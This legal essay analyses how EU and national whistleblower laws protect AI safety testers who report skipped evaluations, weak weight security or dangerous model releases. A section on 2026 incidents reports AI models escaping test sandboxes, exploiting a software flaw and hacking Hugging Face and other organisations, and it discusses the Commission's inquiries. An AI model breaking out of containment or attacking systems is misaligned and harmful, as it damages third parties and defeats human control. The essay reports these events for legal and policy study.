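The two testers' protection depends on whether the manager who cancelled the safety test broke the AI Act or only the company's own release plan. The relevant provision is Article 55(1), which puts four duties on providers of models with systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* and DATUREX, a data protection consultancy, reproduce the wording. The provider must:

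- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", meaning deliberate attempts to make the model do harm
- "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including risks that come from developing the model
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the hardware it runs on.

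Failing to reduce a systemic risk can be unlawful even if the risk hasn't hurt anyone yet and the company has broken no other rule. If a researcher finds that a model helps people attack computer networks and the company does nothing about it, that failure is probably a breach of EU law.

### Which risks are systemic

Article 3(65), which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* quotes in full, defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach so many people or could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on the model.

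Systemic risk covers much of what AI safety researchers worry about, including loss of control and cyber offence, which the European Commission names as examples. It leaves out many ordinary faults. A chatbot that gives one customer wrong tax advice has caused harm, but on too small a scale to count. A leaked customer list may break data protection law, but the leak could have happened at any company and is unrelated to the model's capabilities.

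### Where the duty stops

Article 55 binds only providers of models that the Act classes as having systemic risk. A provider whose model passes the compute threshold can argue to the Commission that the model's characteristics make it safe enough to escape the classification, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The Commission can also add a model to the class. It can do this, for example, after an alert from the panel of outside scientists that advises the AI Office, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

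So a worker at a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can't normally accuse that company of breaching Article 55, however harmful the tool is.

The Act also doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe must be before a provider has to hold a model back, or how much security is "adequate". Mitigating a risk only means reducing it, so any risk that remains does not prove a breach. This vagueness lets a company defend almost any decision for which it has recorded sensible reasons, but it also helps the worker, because a court will find it harder to call their reading of the duty unreasonable.

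### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns this general wording into procedures. Outside experts drafted it, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025. Most leading Western AI companies signed it, but Meta did not (Euronews, 2026).

Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a signatory writes a framework for managing systemic risks. For each model, the signatory identifies the risks, evaluates the model, and compares the results with criteria it has already set for acceptable risk. It may go ahead only if the risks meet those criteria. It also gives the AI Office a report on the model.

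The Code also covers who inside the company is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of one of the Code's commitments, lists four responsibilities that a signatory must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold them must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team that can't get computing time for its tests can therefore point to a specific commitment the company has broken. The analysis concentrates on how to assign the responsibilities because that part of the Code most needs clarifying, so some vagueness remains.

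Breaking the Code is not in itself an infringement of the AI Act, even for a signatory. Under Article 55(2), providers "may rely on" a code to demonstrate that they meet their duties, which apply whether or not they sign. Article 101 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists the conduct for which the Commission can fine model providers, which includes infringing the Act and withholding information but not departing from a code. The Commission does consider a provider's commitments under a code when it sets the amount of a fine.

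Departing from the Code is still useful evidence of a breach. A signatory that skips a promised step has to show that it met its Article 55 duty another way, and if it did nothing instead, it has probably breached the Act. Following the Code doesn't guarantee compliance either. Under the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the Act presumes conformity only for companies that follow harmonised European standards.

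A company that never signed the Code can't breach commitments under it, but Article 55(2) requires the company to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the AI Office now expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. The Code therefore helps in judging Meta's compliance too, but less directly, because Meta may have a different method that works just as well.

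Whether a company has signed the Code affects how easily a worker can show reasonable grounds. An employee of a signatory can compare what the company promised with what it did. If the company skipped a step and the employee sees no sign of a substitute, they have good reason to believe that it breached Article 55. An employee of a non-signatory has to compare the company's practice with the Act's general wording, or with compliance documents that they may never have seen. In both cases, the report is stronger if it alleges a breach of Article 55 and uses the Code as evidence, because if it mentions only the Code, the company can answer that a voluntary code isn't law.

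### A skipped evaluation

Cyber offence is a recognised systemic risk, so if nobody tested the two testers' model for it, the company probably released the model without the evaluation that Article 55 requires.

The company might answer that the Act does not prescribe that particular test and that another evaluation covered the same risk. It might also rely on the Code, which lets signatories do less testing if they can show that a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. Either answer could clear the company, but the testers would still be protected if they had made an honest mistake.

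So the manager probably broke the AI Act as well as the plan, and the testers have reasonable grounds to believe so in both Dublin and Munich. Their case would be weaker if the cancelled test had repeated an earlier one, and they would have almost no case if it had measured how well the model writes marketing copy, because no systemic risk would be involved.

### A known risk that management accepts

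Suppose instead that the company runs the test, and the model gives a novice substantial help in breaking into a hospital's network. The safety team recommends a delay. Management adds a filter that blocks some dangerous requests, judges the remaining risk acceptable and releases the model.

The disagreement alone doesn't show a breach. Article 55 lets the provider choose how to mitigate a risk, and under the Code, the provider decides what is acceptable. If every overruled recommendation counted as a breach, the safety team would in effect have a veto that the Act does not give it.

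Management's opinion isn't decisive either, because the duty is to mitigate the risk, and the AI Office could find that the filter was plainly too weak to do so. The tester needs facts that support such a finding. For example, colleagues may have bypassed the filter in a few minutes and told management. Managers may have loosened the company's criteria after seeing the results, which would defeat the purpose of setting them in advance. Or they may have given the AI Office a milder account of the test than the one they received.

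The report should qualify if the tester has evidence like this. Otherwise, the tester has only a professional opinion that management considered and rejected, and a court could well decide that this is not information on a breach. The report is more likely to qualify the more severe the risk is and the weaker management's reasons are.

### Weak security for model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Suppose an engineer discovers that several hundred employees and contractors can download the weights of the company's best model from a shared server, and that the server keeps no record of who does.

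Inadequate cybersecurity at a provider is the easiest of these cases for the worker, and Koivula and Koch use it as an example of a breach that an employee could report. The Act names the duty specifically, the engineer can describe the fault without predicting what the model might do, and no theft needs to have occurred. The Code also asks signatories to protect their models against both insiders and outside attackers. The company can still argue about what is "adequate", and one employee's unpatched laptop would not be enough to show a breach.

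The engineer should check whether the model is exempt from the Code's security commitment. A signatory doesn't have to meet that commitment for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little. The Act has no such exemption, so the engineer could still rely on Article 55, but with a weaker argument.

### A belief that the company is moving too fast

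The AI Act does not limit how fast companies can develop AI. An engineer who tells the AI Office that their company is racing its competitors and that somebody will get hurt may therefore be right about the danger without reporting a breach of the Act.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. They could do so without alleging that anyone had broken the law. An employee who reports the same concern in general terms doesn't allege a breach either, so the report would not qualify under the Directive.

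The engineer may still know of a breach without recognising it as one. If the company rushed its evaluators, giving them two days instead of six weeks, and they left out the tests for loss of control, the engineer can report a skipped evaluation. The report should describe the missing tests and leave out the general complaint, or at least put it last. If the engineer knows of nothing like this, they will be protected only if national law also covers reports of dangers that break no law.

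### Models that the company has not released

The testers' company had put its model on the market, but many alarming discoveries concern models still in development, and two of the AI Act's exclusions may apply in those cases.

Article 2(6) excludes models that a developer creates and uses solely for scientific research and development. An example would be a small model that a laboratory trains to deceive people purely to study deception. The exclusion does not apply to a commercial model that a developer is preparing to release to customers.

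Article 2(8), the exclusion for research, testing and development before release, is the more serious obstacle. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion. A tester who reports a missing evaluation months before launch may therefore be describing something that is not yet a breach. But if the launch is a week away and management has refused to run the evaluation, a breach is very likely, and the Directive covers reports of very likely breaches. The company cannot use the exclusion to excuse the release itself. So for a model that customers will eventually use, the exclusion mostly affects when a worker can safely report.

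A company may also keep a model for its own staff to use, for example to write code, which is different from testing it. Under the Act, a company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. If the system contains the company's own general-purpose model, the model normally counts as being on the market too. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

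A coding agent that engineers use every day in the Dublin office therefore probably brings its model under Article 55. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the exception and its limits come from recital 97, and a recital can help interpret a duty but can't create one. The argument is even weaker if the agent runs only in San Francisco for staff there, because the company then hasn't supplied anything in the EU. Koivula and Koch's doubt about purely internal use seems most justified in that case.

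### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. According to Soares, Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies.

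Whether this broke the AI Act is disputed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) interviewed people on both sides, whose words are reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to claim that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. Zhang Ying reaches a similar conclusion from the Act's definitions in a Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026). A provider is a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. If that has not happened, there is arguably no provider for Article 55 to bind.

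The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training. Article 55 supports this reading by including risks that stem from a model's development. Recital 114 also supports it by calling for evaluation before a model's first release and for measures throughout its life.

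An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower version, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase but that the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU.

These two statements are hard to reconcile. If the duties apply from pre-training onwards, a company breaches them by testing its models carelessly, even when nothing escapes. On the official's account, the Act applies because of the escape, but no article of the Act gives an escape that effect. Article 2(8) does leave testing "in real world conditions" within the Act, but the Act defines this as testing outside the laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI did not plan for its agents to leave the laboratory.

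For a model that never reaches the market, Scannell's reading fits the text better. The exclusion is in the articles, whereas the clearest language about the lifecycle is in a recital. Article 55's mention of development also fits his reading, if it means that a provider must have dealt with those risks by the time it releases the model.

The Commission has a much better case if the model that escaped was already on the market in some form. Its 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a test version of a released model would not count as a new, unreleased one. Stan identifies one of the two OpenAI models as Sol, the company's flagship. The experts cited by Euronews assumed the models had not yet reached the EU market. If Sol had, the fact that OpenAI was testing it at the time would be a much weaker defence.

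### Reporting the incidents

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required it to do so, but that the duty may not cover similar incidents in future.

One difficulty is the Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. It covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law. It refers to AI systems, not models. Hacking a company might count as serious harm to property, but this isn't clear. The Code deals with serious cybersecurity breaches separately, and signatories promise to make a first report within five days.

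In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from another test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report required by the AI Act. If so, the Commission already accepts that the duty to report can cover an escape during testing. Companies have little reason to stay silent, since the Commission has also made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, notes.

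An engineer who warned that a test environment was insecure, and then saw agents escape from it, does not need to know which reading of the Act the courts will accept. The Commission enforces these duties and has publicly said that they cover the whole lifecycle. A worker who relied on that statement would have a strong claim to reasonable grounds, even if the Court of Justice later rejected the Commission's view. If the agents obtained personal data, the report might also concern a data protection breach, because Article 2(8) does not suspend other EU laws during testing. The Directive has always covered data protection breaches.

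### The Commission's inquiries

Commission officials said on 31 July that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). On 24 August the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk.

In October Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk,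 2026) lists the questions, which included how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would make the research exclusion central to the case. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

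If the Commission opens proceedings, the companies can respond in writing to its preliminary findings, under rules described in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. OpenAI may also have a defence based on timing. Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but the Commission could fine model providers only from 2 August, so the Commission may have to show that the failings continued after that date.

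The inquiries have also given employees something simpler to report. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin said in comments published by The Next Web that refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". An employee who knows that the company left an incident out of its reply can report the omission without working out what the research exclusion covers. The AI Office might not otherwise find out. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, and an open letter that Uuk summarises warns that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations.

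## Which national laws also protect reports of risks that break no rule?

A worker who believes that a lawful AI model could hurt many people has no breach to report under the AI Act, so the Directive alone does not protect them, but national law might. Article 2(2) of the Directive lets member states extend protection to areas or acts that the Directive leaves out, and Article 25 lets them introduce or keep rules more favourable to reporting persons. Member states must still respect the rights of people accused in a report.

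Some of the broadest laws are older than the Directive. Ireland has protected reports of danger since 2014, and France and the Netherlands since 2016. Article 25 bars countries from using the Directive to reduce existing protection, but only in the areas the Directive covers. A danger that breaks no rule is probably outside those areas, so a national parliament could remove protection for reporting it without breaching EU law.

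To compare the national laws, suppose the two testers' company finishes a stronger model. This time it runs every evaluation, adds safeguards and gives the AI Office a full account. But a tester's experiments suggest that a small group could use the model to shut down hospitals and power grids in several countries. The tester estimates a one in twenty chance of this happening over the next five years. Management reads the results, thinks the estimate is too high and releases the model.

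In this example, the release is lawful and the tester knows it. If the tester instead reasonably believed that the release broke Article 55, they would have a claim to protection under the Directive, and the scope of national law would matter much less.

### Laws that cover danger or harm as such

Section 5 of the Law Reform Commission's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014), the consolidated text of the Irish statute, lists nine kinds of "relevant wrongdoing". Some, such as criminal offences, require a broken rule, but damage to the environment and danger to people do not. For a report of danger to people to be protected, the worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show that the health or safety of any individual "is likely to be endangered". The danger can be in Ireland or abroad, which helps when the report concerns an AI model used worldwide. In court, the employer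 has to prove that a disclosure was not protected.

The Dublin tester therefore has a strong claim. The Act excludes matters that a worker is employed to detect, but this exclusion does not apply because the employer itself decided to release the model.

A tester at an independent evaluation firm in Dublin could find it harder to get protection, because the exclusion also covers matters that it is the employer's function to detect. The firm's business is to detect dangers in other companies' models, and the release is the client's act, not the firm's. A literal reading of the exclusion would leave the tester unprotected even when reporting a breach of the AI Act. That would conflict with the Directive, so an Irish court would have good reason to read the exclusion narrowly for breaches of EU law. The tester could not use that argument for a danger that breaks no EU rule.

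In the Netherlands, the Staatsblad's *Wet van 25 januari 2022* (2023) defines wrongdoing (*misstand*) to include an act or omission that affects the public interest by endangering public health or people's safety. An act or omission affects the public interest if it goes beyond personal interests and is structural, serious or extensive. An attack on hospitals in several countries would meet that test.

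The Dutch list of dangers ends with the phrase "as a result of" improper conduct. This phrase might apply to the whole list or only to the last item, danger to the proper functioning of a public service or company. If it applies to the whole list, the tester has to show that the company behaved improperly.

The second reading seems better. The older definition in the Staatsblad (2016) repeated "a danger to" before each item, which makes it more natural to apply the phrase about improper conduct only to the last one. The Dutch whistleblowing authority, Huis voor klokkenluiders (2023), lists danger to people's safety as a separate item and mentions improper conduct only in the item on how the organisation functions. An official brochure from wetbeschermingklokkenluiders.nl (2023) also lists danger to health, safety or the environment separately. None of this binds a court, but even if a court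 required improper conduct for every item, the conduct would not have to be unlawful. A tester could argue that it is improper to release a model after seeing evidence that it could disable hospitals.

Dutch law also covers breaches of an employer's internal rules, if the rules impose a concrete obligation and the employer adopted them under a statutory provision. This could help a worker whose company breaks its own safety plan. The company would answer that Article 55 of the AI Act requires it to mitigate systemic risks but not to write that particular plan. The worker could reply that the plan is how the company carries out Article 55.

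The definition of a whistleblower in France's *LOI n° 2022-401 du 21 mars 2022* (Assemblée nationale et Sénat, 2022) covers people who report "a threat or harm to the general interest", as well as those who report crimes and breaches of law. They must act in good faith and without direct payment. The 2016 definition, quoted in the Assemblée nationale's account of the earlier law, required the threat or harm to be serious. Lawmakers dropped that requirement in 2022, and France's ombudsman says in *La protection des lanceurs d'alerte en France* (Défenseur des droits, 2024) that they deliberately kept one wide regime for all subjects. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and civil society, confirms in the technical annex to its *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* that French law protects reports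 of such threats or harm even if nobody has broken EU or national law.

The reported problem must still be serious enough. According to *Statut de lanceur d'alerte* (2024), by two lawyers in Semaine sociale Lamy, the ombudsman excludes ordinary dysfunctions, such as inefficient division of work, unless they are serious enough to threaten the general interest. The tester's report would meet this threshold. It resembles the Mediator affair, in which a hospital doctor warned of the dangers of a medicine that was still legally on sale in France.

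A tester in Paris could be refused whistleblower status, because French courts have denied it to people who were only doing their jobs. In 2019 the Paris Court of Appeal ruled against a group tax director who had objected to a project as possible tax fraud. The court found that informing the employer of the risks was simply part of the director's role. In 2024 it took a similar view of a head of security whose duties included handling alerts.

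The French ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, takes a more generous position in *La protection des lanceurs d'alerte en France* (2026). It writes that the law does not exclude staff whose job is to identify risks and raise the alarm, and that a compliance officer can make a report after failing to solve the problem through normal duties. The two positions are compatible, because an objection in a release meeting may be part of a tester's job, while a separate report to an authority after management has overruled the tester looks much more like whistleblowing. French law also excludes information covered by national defence secrecy, which could affect a tester who evaluates models for the military.

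Sweden's 2021 whistleblower act covers information about misconduct whose disclosure is in the public interest. It lists breaches of EU law separately, which implies that misconduct doesn't have to be a breach. The Swedish word, *missförhållanden*, can also mean an unsatisfactory state of affairs, so it doesn't necessarily imply an offence. The previous act, from 2016, protected only reports of serious misconduct, meaning crimes punishable by prison or something comparable. The tester has a reasonable case under the current wording, but a court could decide that a careful and lawful decision isn't misconduct, however dangerous the tester thinks it is.

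Denmark's law is also broad. It covers serious offences and "other serious matters", and the EESC's annex gives the example of failing to follow professional standards in a way that may put health or safety at risk. This could help AI testers, although their field has few settled standards. The Code of Practice is an obvious candidate for such a standard, but if the company followed it, the tester would have to show that the matter is serious for some other reason.

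### Laws that add national offences

Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act covers many things that the Directive does not. Section 2 includes every criminal offence, as well as conduct punishable by an administrative fine if the rule broken protects life, limb or health, or the rights of employees. It also lists other laws, now including the AI Act.

All of these depend on a rule, since Section 3 defines a breach as conduct that is unlawful, or abusive because it defeats the purpose of the rules. The Munich tester can report a crime unrelated to EU law, but probably has no protection for reporting a danger that management has lawfully accepted.

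The tester's best argument is that the release is abusive. The AI Act aims to protect health and safety, so a release that endangers thousands of people might defeat its purpose. The argument would work if the company had avoided its duties through a trick such as describing one training run as two to stay below the 10^25 threshold. It is much weaker against a company that did the required work and reached a different conclusion about the remaining risk, because the AI Act also aims to support innovation and does not require providers to remove every risk.

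The tester could gain protection after the release if the model injures people and management knowingly keeps it available, because a warning about further injuries might then concern a criminal offence. In 1990 Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely upheld convictions of managers whose company had kept selling a leather spray after customers reported breathing problems. The tester's warning before the release, which might have prevented the first injuries, would still have been unprotected.

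Spain's Law 2/2023 protects reports of breaches of EU law and of serious or very serious criminal or administrative offences. It can therefore cover subjects far outside the EU list, but it doesn't cover a report that only describes the risks of a lawful AI release, because such a release is not an offence.

Italy is similar. Its 2023 decree defines violations as conduct that consists of specified kinds of unlawful act, so damage to safety is not enough without one. The EESC's annex might suggest otherwise, because it describes the law as covering breaches of EU and national law that harm the public interest or the integrity of an organisation, and also mentions acts that damage safety or public health.

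### Laws that keep close to the EU list

Austria's whistleblower law protects reports of breaches in largely the same areas as the Directive, such as product safety, consumer protection and network security, and adds corruption and abuse of office. It does not cover a tester's report of an AI risk that involves no breach in any of these areas.

Finland's list is similar, with some additions for public money, competition and tax. According to the Research Council of Finland, a public research funder, the law covers acts in the listed areas that are punishable, may lead to a punitive administrative sanction, or may seriously jeopardise the legislation's general-interest aims.

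A Finnish tester could try the last category, which is more promising than anything in Austrian law, but the argument would probably fail. The list includes the security of network and information systems, and a model that helps people attack hospitals might seriously jeopardise the aims of laws on that subject. But the report must concern a breach in that area, and those laws mainly require organisations to secure their own systems, which the tester's company has done.

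### The same report in ten countries

The table assumes that the tester uses a permitted channel, has evidence from work and does not allege a breach of the AI Act.

| Country | Wording that decides the case | Protection for the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland (Dublin tester) | Health or safety likely to be endangered | Very probably |
| Netherlands | Danger to public health or people's safety | Probably |
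| France | Threat or harm to the general interest | Probably, if the report goes beyond normal duties |
| Sweden | Misconduct of public interest | Uncertain, with a reasonable case |
| Denmark | Other serious matters | Uncertain, stronger if the company ignored professional standards |
| Germany (Munich tester) | Crimes, certain fineable offences and breaches of listed laws | Probably not |
| Spain | EU breaches and serious national offences | No |
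| Italy | Specified unlawful acts | No |
| Austria | Breaches in listed areas, and corruption | No |
| Finland | Breaches in listed areas | Probably not |

The answer for the Munich tester covers only the whistleblower act. If the company dismissed the tester, they could still rely on ordinary German dismissal law and the right to freedom of expression.

### How probable and how soon must the harm be?

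An Irish employer might argue that a one-in-twenty chance of disaster isn't "likely". The employer could cite *Kraus v Penna*, a British appeal decision reported in 2004, on a statute that Ireland's act closely follows. A consultant had warned a company that its planned redundancies could break employment law. The tribunal held that "likely" meant more probable than not, so a warning that something could happen was not enough.

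That case concerned a future breach of a legal obligation. The Irish provision on danger is different because it requires that somebody is likely to be endangered, not that anyone is likely to be hurt. A driver who speeds past a school endangers children even if the chance of hitting one is small. On this reading, the Dublin tester must show that the release will probably expose people to a real risk, but need not believe that an attack will probably happen. This is the more natural meaning of "endangered", although a British decision would not stop an Irish court from taking either view.

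Ireland's Supreme Court has also held that even a short statement can be a protected disclosure if it contains information tending to show that someone's health or safety is in danger. The case, *Baranya v Rosderra* (2021), concerned a meat-plant worker who had told his employer that his work was causing him pain. The Irish parliament has since excluded complaints that concern only the worker who makes them, but that exclusion would not cover a warning about hospitals.

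American courts have gone further in defining what counts as a danger. US law protects federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a police chief had told a newspaper that staff shortages put the public at risk. A federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. It would not protect warnings of harm that could occur only in speculative or improbable conditions.

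Under the Chambers factors, the scale of the harm from a catastrophic AI risk favours the tester, while a low probability and a distant date favour the employer. European courts don't have to follow Chambers, and the Irish, Dutch and French provisions do not contain the words "substantial and specific" or set a deadline for the harm. In France, a danger generally has to be imminent or manifest before a worker can go straight to the public because of it, but the definition of a whistleblower has no such condition. A report to the company or an authority can therefore qualify for protection even if the threat is long-term.

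The French ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, has also supported an employee who told the press about a company practice that could irreversibly harm the environment and the local population. It considered the disclosure proportionate to the risk.

Evidence is likely to matter more than the exact percentage. Dutch law requires reasonable grounds based on knowledge gained through work, and Irish law requires the information to have come to the worker's attention in a work-related context. Experiments in which the model disabled a copy of a hospital network would meet both requirements, but a general argument from books and public debate that advanced AI might one day escape human control would not. The French ombudsman has refused whistleblower status to people who made unsupported allegations.

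This makes the protection weakest for the most speculative risks. A researcher who can show what a model did in a test has a good chance of protection under the wide laws, even if their forecast is debatable. Someone who expects a future model to be dangerous but has no results from the current one has little to report. It is best to describe the experiments first, then explain the forecast and its assumptions.

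### Should the EU widen the Directive?

Article 27(3) of *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires the Commission to evaluate the Directive by 17 December 2025 and to consider extending its scope, particularly to workers' health and safety and working conditions. The Commission missed that deadline. *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (Nowers and Terracol, 2026) reports that the Commission was still collecting answers to a questionnaire in April 2026.

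The network of whistleblowing authorities, NEIWA, told the Commission that people often cannot work out whether their concern falls within the Directive. Some report late and others not at all. Member states have tried to solve this by extending their laws, but the differences between those laws complicate cross-border cases. NEIWA proposes a wider minimum scope that covers serious wrongdoing, including breaches of national law, and excludes personal grievances. The EESC's summary of its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* also warns that limiting protection to certain areas of EU law may create legal uncertainty and discourage reporting.

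The two testers illustrate NEIWA's complaint. If both sent the same warning about the same model and the company dismissed them both, only the one in Dublin would have a strong claim. A company that wanted fewer warnings might therefore prefer to put its safety team in Munich rather than Dublin.

Employers can also argue from legal certainty. With a list of laws, a company can train the people who receive reports on what counts. Nobody can draw up a similar list of dangers, and staff at an AI company may disagree in good faith about whether a model is dangerous. Only four of the 40 responses to the EESC's survey came from employers, so its findings on scope are better evidence of what authorities, unions and campaigners want than of what companies could manage.

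This objection is partly right, but companies in Ireland have had to apply a test based on danger since 2014. The Directive's list isn't simple for employers either, because they have to know which EU laws are in its annex and how national law has extended it. With a wide definition, they would have less of that work to do but would face harder decisions about individual reports.

The EESC found that small companies often lack the money and expertise to run internal channels well, and recommends exploring shared channels. Authorities are also under pressure from rising caseloads. In France, complaints to the ombudsman from or about whistleblowers rose from around 80 a year between 2017 and 2020 to more than 900 in 2025. Requests to the environmental inspectorate rose from 149 in 2024 to 765 in 2025.

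These increases are weak evidence against a wide scope. French law already covered threats to the general interest in 2016, yet requests to the ombudsman stayed low for years. They rose sharply around the 2022 reform, which strengthened protection and let whistleblowers go directly to an outside authority. Still, an authority that receives five times as many requests needs more staff, whatever the cause.

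The hardest objection to a law that protects every warning of danger is that it could turn ordinary policy disagreements into legal cases. Safety researchers and managers constantly disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and an employee facing dismissal for poor work might point to an old warning and claim retaliation. In the French cases about the tax director and the head of security, judges tried to separate normal professional advice from whistleblowing, and they may have excluded some people who deserved protection.

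A company can still reject a protected warning and release the model, as long as it doesn't punish the person who gave the warning. It can also dismiss that person for reasons unrelated to the report. Requiring reports to concern serious harm and rest on evidence from work would exclude many of the weaker claims. When a risk could kill large numbers of people, examining some mistaken warnings seems a small burden compared with the harm of losing a correct one.

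The changes under discussion might not help the Munich tester anyway. Many of the people the EESC consulted wanted better coverage of social and workplace problems, which is also the extension mentioned in Article 27(3). NEIWA's "serious wrongdoing" could include a lawful but dangerous release only if lawmakers defined it that way. If they only added breaches of national law, the Directive would move closer to the German model, and the tester would still have no breach to report.

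Nowers and Terracol warn in their subtitle of the "Ugly Risk of Revision". Once the Commission proposes amendments, governments that dislike the Directive can try to weaken it. Article 2(2) of the Directive allows the German parliament to extend its whistleblower act to reports of serious dangers to life and health without waiting for a revision.

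## What does the European Convention on Human Rights add?

If the company dismissed the Munich tester for warning about a lawful release, the German whistleblower act would probably not help. The tester could still argue in a labour court that the dismissal violated their freedom of expression. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects that freedom, which includes passing on information, and it can apply even if nobody has broken a rule.

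The Convention is a treaty of the Council of Europe, not EU law. The Council is a separate organisation of 46 states, including every EU member and the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind is based. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that a state has violated the Convention.

A state may restrict expression only if the restriction has a basis in law, serves one of the aims listed in Article 10, and is "necessary in a democratic society". These aims include protecting confidential information and other people's reputations, so an employer can usually cite one. Most whistleblower cases therefore depend on whether the restriction was necessary, which the Court treats as a question of proportionality.

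### How Article 10 reaches a private employer

The Convention binds only states, so nobody can sue an AI company in the European Court of Human Rights. But the Court confirmed in *Aghajanyan v. Armenia* (2024) that states must sometimes protect free expression, a right under Article 10, against private parties too. States do this largely through their own courts, where the worker sues the employer under ordinary employment law and the judge must apply that law in a way that respects Article 10. If the judge fails to, the worker can bring a complaint against the state to the European Court.

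German employment law allows for this. According to the European Court of Human Rights' summary of German law in *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), an employer needs a "compelling reason" to dismiss someone without notice, and German courts must weigh both sides' interests. The tester's interests include freedom of expression.

### The six criteria

The Court first set out its test for whistleblowers in the case of Iacob Guja, head of the press department at Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. He lost his job after giving newspapers evidence of political interference in criminal justice. The Court unanimously found a violation and awarded him €10,000, according to its press release, *Grand Chamber Judgment Guja v. Moldova* (2008).

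Fifteen years later the Grand Chamber, the Court's highest formation, restated the six criteria in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023).

| Criterion | *Guja* (2008) | What *Halet* (2023) added or confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Superiors or an authority first, the public as a last resort | The order is not absolute and depends on the circumstances |
| Authenticity | The worker must check the information as far as circumstances permit | A worker who checked carefully is not refused protection just for being wrong |
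| Good faith | A grudge or hope of gain weakens the claim | A mere rumour is not enough |
| Public interest | Illegal conduct or wrongdoing | Also lawful but reprehensible conduct, and some matters of public debate |
| Harm | Damage to the public authority | All harmful effects, including those on third parties and the public |
| Penalty | Its severity and consequences | The combined effect of several penalties, and whether they deter others |

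No criterion ranks above the others. The Court examines each one and then decides whether the penalty was proportionate overall.

The Convention differs most clearly from the Directive in how it treats good faith. A researcher who reports a breach out of spite keeps the Directive's protection but may lose some of the Convention's.

### Halet and the leaked tax returns

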